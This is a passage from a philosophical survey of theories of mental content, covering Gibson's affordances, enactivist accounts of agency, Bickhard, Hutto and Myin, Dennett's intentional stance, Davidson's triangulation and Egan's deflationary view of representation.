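A standing person's hip is one leg length above the floor. If she could raise her thigh until it pointed straight up, her knee would be one upper-leg length above her hip, and her foot would hang one lower-leg length below her knee. The formula gives the height of that foot above the floor. If the upper and lower leg make up the whole leg, this height is twice the length of the upper leg, so a ratio of 0.88 corresponds to an upper leg that is 44% of the leg's length.

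The other two experiments were about comfort. Warren measured how much energy people used to climb steps of different heights. The height that took the least energy, about a quarter of leg length, predicted which steps people preferred just by looking.

So people's judgments about stairs depend on the fit between step and body, not on the step's height alone. *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances* describes similar later studies of catching objects, crossing ditches and passing under barriers. Both broad-shouldered and narrow-shouldered people turn sideways at openings narrower than about 1.2 or 1.3 times their shoulder width.

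But none of this shows that people perceive the fit directly. A visual system that estimated the height of the step and compared it with a stored estimate of leg length would also produce a constant ratio, and it would rely on representations to do so. Leg length also can't be all that matters, because a hurdler and an old man with stiff hips may have legs of the same length but differ in how high they can step. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that researchers define critical points in very different ways, often as the limit of what people can do, which makes studies hard to compare. The step that someone judges climbable half the time may not be the highest she can climb.

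Gibson needs a pattern in the light that depends on the ratio itself, and eye height may provide one. On level ground, the horizon crosses every object at the height of the observer's eyes. She can therefore see that a step is a third as high as her eyes without knowing either height in centimetres. In 1987, Leonard Mark put people on ten-centimetre blocks and asked how high a seat they could sit on. Their judgments were wrong at first but improved with time on the blocks, even though they didn't practise sitting. This fits Gibson's theory well, but people could also have been updating stored measurements of their bodies.

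An older objection is that light cannot determine what is out there, because infinitely many scenes would produce the same image. Warren replies that patterns of light are informative within the physical and ecological constraints of a species' niche. Most of the scenes that could in principle produce an image never occur where the animal lives. On this view, fit matters to perception in a way it didn't in the Twin Earth case, because the same pattern of light can be informative in one environment and useless or misleading in another.

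James Gibson's examples of misleading light involve glass. In a 1960 experiment, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk laid a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop. Many crawling infants patted the glass but would not venture onto it. An adult who walks into a closed glass door makes the opposite mistake. James Gibson explains that the light did not specify a barrier, or not well enough, and that a little dirt on the glass would have prevented the collision. That explains why the adult made a mistake, but not why it counts as a mistake. The adult took the way to be clear when it wasn't, which looks like misrepresentation. Gibson could answer that the only error is an action that fails. But then he needs a standard of failure, and the standards that success semantics and teleosemantics offer include correctness conditions.

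### Do affordances belong to the environment?

Gibson wrote that an affordance "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer", and his followers disagree about what kind of thing an affordance is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the standard view since 1981 has been that affordances are dispositional properties of objects. A pane of glass is fragile even if nobody ever hits it, because it would break if somebody did. Likewise, a step is climbable even if nobody climbs it, though climbing it takes an organism with the ability to climb.

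Anthony Chemero, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, holds that an affordance is a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its situation. He argues that abilities, unlike dispositions, can fail even when the conditions are right. Salt always dissolves in the right conditions, but a capable climber sometimes trips on an ordinary step. He concludes that the climber's ability is not a disposition paired with a matching disposition in the step. Defenders of the standard view, which treats it as one, can reply that some dispositions show themselves only most of the time, or that the conditions weren't quite right when the climber tripped.

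Ugur (2010) notes that a six-legged robot may be able to cross a stair that a wheeled one cannot. The standard view can explain this as a disposition of the stair that only the first robot can trigger, and Chemero can explain it as a relation that only the first robot has to the stair. The two views disagree more about Gibson's empty niches. A lock can be openable by a key that nobody has ever cut, so a disposition could exist without any animal to use it, while Chemero's relation requires something with the ability. Gibson's remarks on empty niches favour the standard view, and his remark that affordances point both ways favours Chemero's. On either view, we can't say what a step affords without mentioning what some animal can do, so the dispute makes little difference to whether perception depends on fit.

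### Self-production and sense-making

Gibson took animals for granted and did not explain why anything is good or bad for them, but enactivists try to. Steiner (2019), in *Content, Mental Representation and Intentionality*, notes that some philosophers use "enactive" only for the idea that perception and action aren't separate processes. Others, such as Francisco Varela and Ezequiel Di Paolo, use it for a broader view on which cognition is necessarily an activity of living creatures.

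Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana, both Chilean biologists, started with the cell in the 1970s. Chemical reactions inside a cell make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. The cell therefore produces the parts and the boundary that make it one thing. Maturana and Varela called this self-production "autopoiesis".

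In a 2005 paper, Di Paolo argued that self-production isn't enough for anything to matter to a cell. A cell either keeps producing itself or stops, and that alone doesn't make one living state better than another. He therefore added adaptivity as a requirement. An adaptive system responds differently to changes that move it towards the limit of what it can survive and changes that move it away, and it acts to turn the first kind into the second before it reaches the limit. On Di Paolo's view, an adaptive, self-producing system makes sense of its surroundings, because they can be better or worse for it by a standard that comes from how it stays alive.

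The usual example is a bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swimming towards sugar. When its whip-like filaments turn one way, they bundle together and push it roughly straight ahead for a second or so. When some of them turn the other way, the bundle comes apart, and the bacterium tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Its receptors respond to the current sugar concentration, while a slower chemical process keeps a trace of the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tumbles later, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away and it gradually gets closer.

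The sugar molecules would be there without the bacterium, but they are food only for something that can digest them. Enactivists say that the sugar gradient has significance for the bacterium and that swimming up it is sense-making. Sugar resembles an affordance in being food only in relation to an organism, but Di Paolo also has an account of why the bacterium's success counts as success for the organism itself.

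Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use, and that mutants unable to digest galactose, a sugar, still swim towards it. In these cases, the steering does not depend on whether the bacterium benefits from the chemical. It looks like a fixed response that evolution favoured because the chemicals were usually food, which is how Millikan would describe it. Enactivists can cite two other cases that fit adaptivity better. *E. coli* also has a receptor that responds to the state of its own energy production, and Di Paolo and colleagues have modelled bacteria that steer entirely by their metabolism.

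Still, enactivists and Millikan use different standards even when they agree that a response is useful. If an exact copy of a living bacterium formed by chance, it would have no proper functions on Millikan's account. Enactivists could still say that food is good for it, because it would be producing itself and could fail to do so.

### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde generalized from cases like this to a definition of agency. They require an agent to have individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

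A system is an individual if the system itself distinguishes what belongs to it from what doesn't. A cell holds itself together as a unit by making its own parts and boundary. An observer can call a rock and the moss on it one system, but nothing about the rock and the moss holds them together as a unit.

Interactional asymmetry means that a system is sometimes the source of what happens between it and its environment. A system and its environment always affect each other, as a leaf and the wind do. An agent also changes how they affect each other, and its own state causes the change. For example, when a gull tilts its wings, the same wind carries it in another direction.

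Normativity means that the system regulates these changes according to a norm, so it can succeed or fail. The norm has to come from the system's own organization, not just from an observer. A person's tremor starts in her body and moves her hand, but she is not regulating it towards any result, so it fails this condition even if it meets the other two.

The authors combine these conditions by defining an agent as an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. The bacterium qualifies when it puts off a tumble, but not when a current carries it along. Dennett's two-bitser does not qualify. Its owner decides whether the unit is the coin checker or the whole drinks machine, and the standard of success is the owner's profit. (Most enactivists reject chatbots on similar grounds.)

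The definition is harder to apply to people. A woman on hunger strike is plainly acting, even though the strike may kill her. If survival were the only norm, the definition would get this case badly wrong. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde leave room for other norms, and enactivists often mention habits. A smoking habit, for example, sustains itself because each cigarette makes the next one more likely, and it can do so even while damaging the smoker's lungs. Allowing norms of this kind is sensible, but it makes the third condition easier to meet, and enactivists then have to say which self-sustaining patterns produce real norms.

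### Bickhard: errors that the system can detect

Mark Bickhard also begins with systems that keep themselves going, but he wants to explain representation. *The Interactivist Model* (2009) sets out a view he had been developing for decades. He often uses the example of a candle flame, which melts wax and draws in fresh air, and so helps to maintain the conditions it needs. A flame can't do anything different when the wax runs out, but a bacterium can switch between swimming and tumbling when conditions change.

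A creature with several options needs a way to choose among them. According to Bickhard, some of its inner states indicate which interactions are possible now and how they would turn out. For example, a state in a frog might indicate that flicking its tongue to the left would end in swallowing. The indication presupposes that the surroundings are right for this. If the frog flicks its tongue and swallows nothing, the indication was false, and the frog's own state after the flick differs from the one indicated. The frog can use this difference to do something else or to learn.

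Bickhard argues that theories like Millikan's don't account for a system's ability to detect its own errors. When a toad turns towards a piece of card, Millikan counts its state as false because of how similar states helped its ancestors, but the toad has no access to that history. Bickhard thinks error has to be detectable by the system, at least in principle, because otherwise the system could never correct itself. Millikan could reply that a creature can be wrong without being able to find out, as when people die with false beliefs they had no chance to test. But Bickhard doesn't require that a creature find every mistake, and his point about learning is strong, because an animal can't adjust its behaviour to an error that makes no difference to anything inside it.

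Bickhard's view gives the frog's state rather thin content. If the frog swallows a pellet, flicking its tongue has turned out as the state indicated, so the state was true unless it also indicated later effects such as digestion. Bickhard would accept that representation starts with how interactions go and that representing objects comes later. A child with a wooden block can look at it, turn it over, drop it and pick it up again, and each action makes others possible. This web of possibilities stays the same when she moves the block to another room, but changes if someone burns it. For Bickhard, her representation of the block consists in this stable web.

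### Hutto and Myin: minds without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin don't think that the frog's state has any content, thick or thin. As Steiner reconstructs it, their 2013 book argues that no brain state has content naturally, meaning without getting it from anyone's practices. Mental representations, as their proponents conceive of them, are brain states that do have content naturally, so Hutto and Myin conclude that they don't exist.

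The second premise is the controversial one. Hutto and Myin defend it with what they call the hard problem of content. A naturalistic theory has to start with something that has no content, usually a correlation, like the one between a doorbell's ring and someone at the door. In their view, selection might explain why a frog has a state that correlates with flies and what the state is for, but not how the state could describe anything correctly or incorrectly. They conclude that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's either assume content from the start or fail to explain it.

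Raleigh explains in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science* that Hutto and Myin accept true or false thoughts in language users and deny them only to "basic" minds. In their view, a basic mind is directed at things in its environment because evolution and experience have shaped it to respond to them, but it doesn't represent them as being any particular way. Creatures acquire mental content when they take part in social practices that have public symbols and norms for using them correctly.

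Hutto and Myin therefore treat mind as relational, but they don't treat content as relational in the way Millikan does. On their view, an organism has a basic mind because of how it engages, and has engaged, with its environment, but no amount of success in that environment gives its states content. A person's thoughts depend on a community's practices, not on how well she does in her niche.

Raleigh is sympathetic to the social story, though he says that Hutto and Myin give few details of it. He objects that it doesn't support their claim that attributing content to parts of the brain is a confusion. He borrows an example from Dennett. Even if a calculator's numerals have only derived content, we can still explain how the calculator works by saying that one part subtracts and another carries the one. Parts of a person's brain might likewise have content derived from her social practices.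 This seems right, but it doesn't explain how parts of the toad's brain could have content, since the toad has no such practices. Raleigh also mentions a different objection, from Korbak, that even simple biological signalling might count as using symbols by Hutto and Myin's standards, in which case there would be no basic minds left.

Hutto and Myin also argue that content would add nothing to an explanation of behavior, because the physical properties of a brain state already explain the movements it causes. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, replies with an idea from Dretske. Suppose that a state in a farmhand's brain occurs when she sees a cow, and occasionally when she mistakes a horse for one. Fetching a milking stool in response to the state is useful only if there is a cow, so learning strengthens the link between the state and that action because of the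 cows. The state's relation to cows therefore explains why it now makes her fetch a stool rather than a saddle. Dretske called this a structuring cause, as opposed to the triggering cause that sets off a particular movement.

Hutto and Myin could accept all of this explanation and still refuse to call the relation content. The dispute then risks being only about a word. But the farmhand sometimes takes a milking stool to a horse, which is hard to explain without saying that she mistook the horse for a cow. Learning from past success seems to have given her state a correctness condition, or something that plays the same role.

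Steiner points out that one can also resist the argument by keeping mental representations and giving up their content. Noam Chomsky, for example, identifies representations by their role in the mind's computations and thinks that notions like reference have no place in a science of them. This approach would protect much of cognitive science from Hutto and Myin's argument, but it doesn't explain what a mental state is about.

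### Thinking about what isn't there

People think about dead relatives, cancelled weddings and prime numbers. None of these is in their surroundings, so it's hard to see how thinking about them could consist in dealing skilfully with those surroundings. Andy Clark calls tasks that seem to require internal representations "representation-hungry". He allows for representations in these cases, but agrees with much of what ecological psychologists say about simpler ones.

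Gibson says that we are aware of what a postbox affords whether or not it is in sight. This is reasonable for a postbox around the corner, but it does not work for one that the council removed last year. That postbox affords nothing, yet someone may still believe it is there.

Bickhard suggests that a person might represent an absent thing as something they could reach through a series of other interactions, such as walking home and opening a drawer. To explain abstract thought, he proposes that people can reflect on their own ways of interacting. A child who counts pebbles and then spoons may notice something common to the two activities, which is a start on representing numbers. The proposal is plausible for small numbers but barely developed for infinite sets, though nobody else has an agreed account of how people represent those either.

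Hutto and Myin hold that only language users think about absent and abstract things, so they can explain such thought by social practices. This seems to exclude some animals that also think about absent things. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment with scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it. The jays preferred worms to peanuts, but some had learned that worms go bad. In the tests, each bird hid one food, hid the other five days later, and searched four hours after that. If the birds that had learned this hid the worms second, they searched mostly where they had put the worms. If they hid the worms first, leaving time for them to go bad, they searched mostly for the peanuts. The experimenters had removed the food before the searches, so the birds could not have followed its smell.

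Hutto and Myin can say that hiding the food left traces in the jay's brain that guide its search without representing anything. But the traces have to differ according to what the bird hid, where, and how long ago. If someone had swapped the worms and the peanuts, the bird would have gone to the wrong place, and we would naturally explain this by saying it was mistaken about where the worms were. Jays do not have public symbols, so this is good evidence for content without language.

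### A mind in every cell?

If every adaptive cell makes sense of its world, and making sense of a world is enough to have a mind, then every bacterium has a mind. Evan Thompson accepts something close to this conclusion in *Mind in Life* (2007), where he argues that life and mind have the same basic organization and that human minds are a much richer form of it.

The conclusion is harder to accept for our own cells. Some white blood cells chase bacteria through the body by following chemical traces, much as *E. coli* follows sugar. A white blood cell makes its own membrane, changes direction because of its own state, and may catch its target or lose it. It seems to meet the three conditions for agency about as well as the bacterium it is chasing. Even if the chase serves the body and not the cell, which often dies soon afterwards, the cell may still be acting. A honeybee dies after stinging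 a mammal to defend its hive, and we don't normally conclude that the bee wasn't acting.

A better reply is to accept that these cells are agents in an undemanding sense but deny that this gives them minds. The three conditions are conditions for agency and do not mention belief or experience. An enactivist who gives this reply needs a further condition for having a mind. One suggestion is that, besides a metabolism that keeps its body alive, an organism must have a nervous system whose patterns of activity sustain themselves, as habits do. That would exclude bacteria and white blood cells, but it would also mean that self-production is only part of what makes something a mind.

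Hutto and Myin can attribute minds more widely, because saying that a bacterium has a basic mind does not imply that it has any thoughts about sugar. But if a basic mind requires neither content nor consciousness, it is hard to say what we would leave out by describing the bacterium only as a living thing that responds usefully to its surroundings.

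## Content as part of an interpretation or explanation

Millikan and Neander look for facts about the toad or its ancestors that settle what its visual state represents. Interpretive theories start instead with someone trying to make sense of the toad. On these theories, a state has a certain content if attributing that content to it is part of a good way of predicting or explaining what the system does.

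The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) contrasts two ways of thinking about belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, which is a fact about a person's insides that others can only guess at. On the second, it is like having style, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett thinks that belief is perfectly objective, but that we can find it only by using a particular strategy to predict behaviour and seeing how well it works.

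### The intentional stance

To predict when an alarm clock will ring, you could examine its parts and apply the laws of physics, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. It is much easier to take the design stance, which means assuming that the clock will work as designed and checking the alarm setting. You can do this without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. But if something stops the clock from working as designed, such as being filled with liquid helium, you have to go back to physics.

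The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, and then what it ought to want, given its place in the world and its purpose. She predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett's working rule for attributing beliefs is to credit a system with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. Someone sitting in a lecture room normally knows where the door is. She probably doesn't know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, although she could easily count them. The rule attributes slightly too much, since people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs. To attribute a false belief, an interpreter has to explain how it arose, and the explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who falsely believes there is a snake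 on the next barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is close by and that he seems to see a snake on it.

It follows that believers are mostly right. Dennett supposes for the sake of argument that Democritus's physics was entirely false. Democritus still knew which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals, and he had far more beliefs of that kind than theories about atoms.

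For Dennett, a system has a mind only if there is some general fit between what it has encountered, what it needs and what it does. This fit is also a guide to the content of its mind. Dennett thinks evolution makes it safe to assume such a fit in people. The fit does not require success, because a farmer whose crops fail in a flood is as predictable as her luckier neighbour. But if a creature's behaviour bore no sensible relation to its surroundings or needs, nobody could predict what it would do by asking what it ought to think, and on Dennett's view it would have no beliefs.

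The resulting definition is generous. A believer is any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. The strategy works very well on people, fairly well on other mammals and chess computers, and slightly on clams. An electrician even told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. A lectern might seem to qualify too, if we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. But we already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, so the supposition gives us no new predictions. (Later writers have tried to make this sort of test mathematically exact.)

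### The thermostat and its niche

A thermostat is about the simplest system to which the strategy usefully applies. We might say it believes that the room is too cold, or that the boiler is off. Dennett objects that this attributes too much to the device, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so he replaces the words with letters. The thermostat can believe that the A is too F, and that if it wants the A to be less F it should do K. The same control mechanism, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it makes F stand for "cold" rather than "empty" or "slow".

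Now suppose that an engineer improves it. She gives it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. She adds some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. She also gives it more tasks, such as choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

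Each addition connects F to something else. When F was connected only to one sensor and one switch, it could be interpreted as "the tank is too empty" just as well as "the room is too cold". The first interpretation makes much less sense once F also arises from the sight of shivering people and leads to orders for fuel. Dennett borrows a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. A short coded message may have several unrelated solutions, but the longer the message, the less likely it is to have more than one. Eventually we say that the device has beliefs about heat, partly because we "cannot imagine another niche in which it could be placed where it would work".

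The improved device and its surroundings constrain each other. If we hold its inner state fixed, it needs a very specific environment to work properly. If its state can change and we move it somewhere new, its sensors will usually detect the difference and put it into a state that suits the new place.

The device's organisation still doesn't determine which boiler its states are about, because a second boiler of the same kind would suit it equally well. Dennett says they are about the boiler it is fastened to. He says the same about people, since even a human being could not tell Earth from Putnam's Twin Earth. The number of possible interpretations falls as a system becomes more complicated, but never to one, so the system's actual location has to determine which of the remaining interpretations is right.

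This explains well why a person's beliefs are so much more specific than a thermostat's. But it doesn't settle the dispute about the toad, because in any niche where a toad would thrive, most small things that move along their own length are good to eat. The argument also depends on a standard for working properly. The owner sets that standard for the thermostat, but for the toad Dennett has to rely on natural selection, as Millikan does.

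### Davidson on charity and triangulation

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, applied a similar idea to speakers. According to *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (Verheggen, 2018), Davidson wanted to know what it is for words to mean what they do. He approached the question by asking what it would take to understand a foreign speaker without knowing what any of her words mean or much about what she thinks.

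Suppose a speaker says the same sentence whenever a bus arrives. She may be saying that a bus has come, or she may think that buses are trains and be saying that a train has come. We could work out either her beliefs or the meaning of her words if we knew the other, but we know neither.

Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true, by the interpreter's own standards, and works out what her words mean on that basis. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, he thought that interpretation was impossible without this principle. He later divided it into two. Under correspondence, the interpreter takes the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world that he would respond to in her place. Under coherence, he takes her beliefs to be reasonably consistent with one another.

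Charity requires an interpreter to know which features of the world a speaker is responding to. When a small child sees a dog and says "dog", the causes of her word include the light reaching her eyes, the dog, and the breeder who sold it. Davidson's later work adds a second person. The child's mother also responds to the dog, and she and the child respond to each other's responses. If we trace the causes of both responses back, they meet at the dog, whereas different light reaches each person's eyes. Davidson called this triangulation. In a passage that James quotes in *Triangulating Triangulation*, Davidson insists that the interaction itself gives language its content, and that neither party is simply grasping a meaning that was already there.

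Montminy distinguishes two reasons why Davidson thought triangulation was necessary for thought. The first is that without it, nothing would settle which cause a creature was responding to. The second is that a thinker needs the concept of objective truth, which nobody can acquire alone. When a child says "dog" and her mother says "fox", the child can learn that things may not be as they seem to her. Davidson concluded that a Robinson Crusoe who had been alone all his life would have no thoughts.

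The first reason is weaker than it looks. The two responses also have the dog's surface and, further back, the breeder as common causes. A second person therefore rules out some candidates but leaves many, and the theorist still has to say which one counts. The second reason sets very demanding requirements for thought, and would presumably rule it out in Clayton and Dickinson's scrub jays. A lifelong Crusoe who buried fish and came back for it would do at least as well as the jays. He might never have reflected on the difference between truth and error, but it is hard to believe that he had no idea where his fish was until someone else arrived.

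### Egan: content as a gloss

Frances Egan applies the interpretive idea to the inner states that cognitive scientists study, although she does not call herself an interpretivist. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she is as much a realist as Shea about vehicles, the physical states that bear content, but she thinks their everyday contents depend partly on what a scientist is trying to explain.

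Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, illustrates this with a model of reaching by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise. To pick up a cup, the brain has to work out how far its hand must travel and in what direction. According to the model, part of the brain does this by subtraction:

required movement = position of target − position of hand

If the hand is 10 centimetres to the right of some starting point and 20 in front of it, and the cup is 30 to the right and 50 in front, the hand must move 20 to the right and 30 forward. A sailor could use the same calculation to find a course to treasure if he knew the positions of his ship and the treasure relative to his home port. The mathematical description therefore applies to the mechanism whatever the mechanism is for.

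Egan's other main example comes from David Marr's theory of vision. An early stage of vision takes in the brightness at each point in the image on the retina, smooths out small irregularities and finds where the brightness changes sharply. The same calculation might process sound in a different animal. In our surroundings, sharp changes that show up at several scales usually come from something physical, such as the boundary of an object or a change in the lighting. This fact explains why the calculation helps us to see.

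What Egan calls the "theory proper" consists of the function, the steps of the calculation, the physical structures that carry them out and the relevant facts about the environment. She thinks these are enough to explain the animal's success. A scientist who adds that one of the structures represents an edge is giving an "intentional gloss", an informal description that connects the mathematics with what the scientist set out to explain, which is how an animal sees what is where.

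The choice of gloss depends on what a scientist wants to explain. A biologist explaining a frog's role in its pond will probably say that its visual state represents a fly. One studying the visual mechanism may prefer "small dark moving thing", and one interested in the frog's nutrition may prefer "food". If Egan is right, there is no single fact for Millikan and Neander to disagree about, and their theories can reasonably give different answers because they serve different purposes. Fit still limits which gloss a scientist can choose. To interpret a system's states as representing the Dow Jones index, she would have to show that they track the index, and a frog's states do not.

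Misrepresentation also depends on the task. In dim light, someone may take a shadow for the edge of a step. Marr's filter has done its usual calculation perfectly well, but on this occasion the calculation has not helped her to see what is there. Egan says that the filter misrepresents the shadow only in relation to the job of seeing. (This also determines her verdict on a mechanism that someone moves to another environment.)

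William Bechtel objects that neuroscientists treat content as something to discover. In the 1970s they found that certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, now called place cells, fire when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings, and they later found others that respond to the direction of its head. Egan replies that the achievement was finding out what makes the cells fire and how their firing affects the rat's behavior. In her view, calling this "representing a place" is only a convenience.

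Egan's reply works well when the rat is in the place in question. But when a rat stops at a fork, place cells can also fire for places further along a path, and the rat's current location doesn't explain that firing. It is natural to say that the cells stand in for somewhere the rat may go. Egan could still describe this without mentioning content, by citing the cells' earlier connection with that place and their effect on the rat's choice. But her description would then include nearly everything that Shea would count as representing the place. They would still disagree about whether those facts give the cells a correctness condition or only give a scientist a reason to talk as if they had one.

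### Adequacy for a purpose

Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, also ties content to purposes, but to those of the system that has the representation. Pesonen starts from scientific models. The Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey leave out so much that they are false of any real foxes and hares, yet ecologists can still learn from them. Pesonen concludes that a model represents something if it lets its user draw useful conclusions about that thing, and that we should ask whether the model is adequate for the purpose before asking whether it is accurate.

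Almost anything can be a model in this sense. You can use a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug on a café table to show someone where Vilnius, Kaunas and Klaipėda are. The pepper mill represents Kaunas only during that conversation, so it would be silly to ask whether it *really* represents Kaunas.

The pepper mill represents Kaunas because you say so, but nobody says what the models in a person's head represent. If another mental representation had to settle that, the account would be circular. Pesonen appeals to learning instead. Suppose your employer gives you a new task in the same office, and your old habits no longer get you what you want. Drawing on research on learning from reward, Pesonen suggests that the brain keeps separate models for separate tasks, picks one that suits the cues, and uses it to predict what will happen. If the predictions keep failing, the brain switches to another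 model or builds a new one. On this account, a model is about the situation in which a person learned to use it and in which it now guides her.

This avoids one circularity but risks another, because Pesonen describes the learning as goal-directed, and goals, like the desires in Whyte's theory, already have content. An account of learning from reward might explain simple goals without presupposing content, but someone still has to develop it.

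Error is also a problem for Pesonen, who holds that a model has gone wrong when its predictions differ from what the person observes. This is close to Bickhard's account of error. Suppose Ben thinks that his neighbour's dog bites, so he crosses the road every morning to avoid it. He never gets bitten, and nothing he observes contradicts his model. If the dog is harmless, Ben is wrong about it even though his model has served his purpose. Pesonen can answer that the model would fail for other purposes, such as finding a pet for his children. That is true, but then the standard is how well the model would serve many possible purposes, as in success semantics, and this begins to look a lot like truth.

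### Does content depend on who is looking?

The obvious worry about all these views is that they make content relative to an observer. Robert Nozick put a version of it to Dennett, using the example of Martians who know enough physics to predict everything people do, including tomorrow's share prices, by tracking particles. The Martians would no more need to think of us as believers than a good engineer needs to think of a thermostat as one. If being a believer means being predictable from the intentional stance, then we may be believers only for observers who can't predict us without it.

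Dennett replies that anyone may decline to take the stance, but that decision doesn't affect how well it would work. The Martians would also miss what different ways of placing the same stock order have in common, because a description of the particles doesn't show it. When a broker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they can predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or a different broker could have placed it, with the same effect on the market.

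In another of his examples, a woman answers the telephone, says that her caller will be home with the boss within the hour, and asks the caller to buy some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. To make the same prediction, a Martian would have to calculate every turn and near-collision on the drive home.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, develops this reply into a general test. As Freeborn (2026) restates it in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a pattern in some data is real if a finite description of it is shorter than a full list of the data and supports predictions that are clearly better than chance. One of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, a grid whose squares turn on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is an arrangement of five "on" squares that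 reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict that the glider will be 100 squares further along after 400 steps, if nothing gets in its way, without calculating the steps in between.

Dennett requires only that an interpretation would succeed. This is a good answer to the crudest form of the worry that beliefs depend on an interpreter. The glider was there before anyone noticed it, and a woman can have beliefs even if nobody ever interprets her. Dennett's requirement also avoids a regress. If a person had beliefs only when an interpreter attributed them, the interpreter would need beliefs too, and so would need another interpreter.

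Dennett's strategy of interpretation is less good at settling which beliefs a person has. As McAllister points out, data contain many patterns, and Dennett concedes that two rival interpretations of the same person might be about equally good and better than all the others. He thinks there would then be no further fact about which was right, but he expects that in practice people are complicated enough to rule out such rivals. That expectation is plausible for beliefs about where the milk is, but less so for a man who insists that his marriage is happy and has quietly opened a separate bank account. Dennett admits that his strategy gives no stable answer in cases of self-deception.

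The test is also permissive. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter one: a system properly has a pattern only if a short program can translate its physical states into that pattern. This would exclude interpretations that someone has to make up case by case, but it would not exclude the interpretation of a thermostat. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* would allow an intentional explanation only where it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. For example, an animal gets food in many ways and in response to many cues, and its physiology alone would not group these together. A simple thermostat presumably fails this condition, since one mechanism explains everything it does.

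Even a strict test of this kind concerns patterns in behaviour. Dennett himself says that finding such a pattern doesn't show that there is a matching one in the brain, with a separate inner state for each belief. Someone who thinks that real belief requires the right inner states can therefore accept everything he says about Martians and still doubt that predictability is enough. (David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" is meant to leave that question open.)

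Egan replies differently. She agrees that a state's everyday content depends on somebody's purposes, but says that the vehicle, its causes and effects, and its correlations with things in the environment do not. Flies would usually cause a certain visual state in a frog, and that state would lead the frog to snap its tongue, even if no biologist had ever seen a frog.

How much this secures depends on whether the mathematical description is as independent of observers as the causes are. A circuit that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if we read high as 1 and low as 0, but "or" if we read high as 0 and low as 1. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, warns that if everyday content is a gloss and helps to identify which computation a system performs, then the computation is partly a gloss too. Facchin (2021), in *Troubles with mathematical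 contents*, argues that mathematical contents are also indeterminate.

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan concedes much of this. She sees little point in asking whether a neural structure *really* represents a particular vector, and says that the mathematical description is justified because it captures the causal organisation. Her position is consistent, but it leaves only the causes and correlations fully independent of the observer. Causes and correlations are not accurate or inaccurate by themselves, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake only relative to someone's gloss.

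Many people could accept that a frog's state has content only relative to a gloss. It is harder to accept this about the biologist who studies the frog, and Egan extends her account to everyday talk about what people think. A biologist who describes the frog's state as about "fly" rather than "food" has a purpose, and her purpose is about frogs. If it is about frogs only relative to a further gloss, someone must have a purpose in giving that gloss too. Dennett can stop this regress because he needs only a pattern that an interpreter could find. Egan can stop it by saying that scientists studying the biologist would also describe her in terms of causes, without mentioning content. But then the purposes that were supposed to explain why we attribute one content and not another are no longer part of the explanation either.

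## Whether content changes when the environment does

Internalists can avoid this regress. If the biologist's purposes get their content from what goes on inside her, nobody needs to supply a gloss for them, and they keep that content wherever she goes. Most people probably start out with a view like this. If someone moved you to Twin Earth in your sleep, you would expect to wake up with the beliefs you had the night before. Brook and Stainton (2007), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, observe that our contents seem to stay with us whatever our surroundings, and they think Fodor gives this idea too little credit. Descartes relied on it in his first *Meditation*, where he supposed that his experiences might be the same even if he were dreaming.

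### Fodor's case for ignoring the environment

Fodor turned Descartes's thought into advice for psychologists. His 1980 paper on "methodological solipsism", which appears in Haugeland's collection *Mind Design*, starts from the idea that thinking is computation. A computer manipulates symbols according to their form, regardless of what they stand for. Fodor calls this the formality condition. If minds meet it, the senses affect thinking only through the symbols they write into memory, and the same symbols would have the same effect whether they came from eyes facing a real scene or from a demon typing them in.

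Fodor's example is a program by Terry Winograd that works with imaginary toy blocks. It stacks them on request, reports where they are, remembers where they were and discusses its plans in something close to English. Winograd arranged the computer's memory to be as it would be if the blocks existed. Fodor says that all the machine's beliefs are false and calls it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". Real blocks would not change how the program works.

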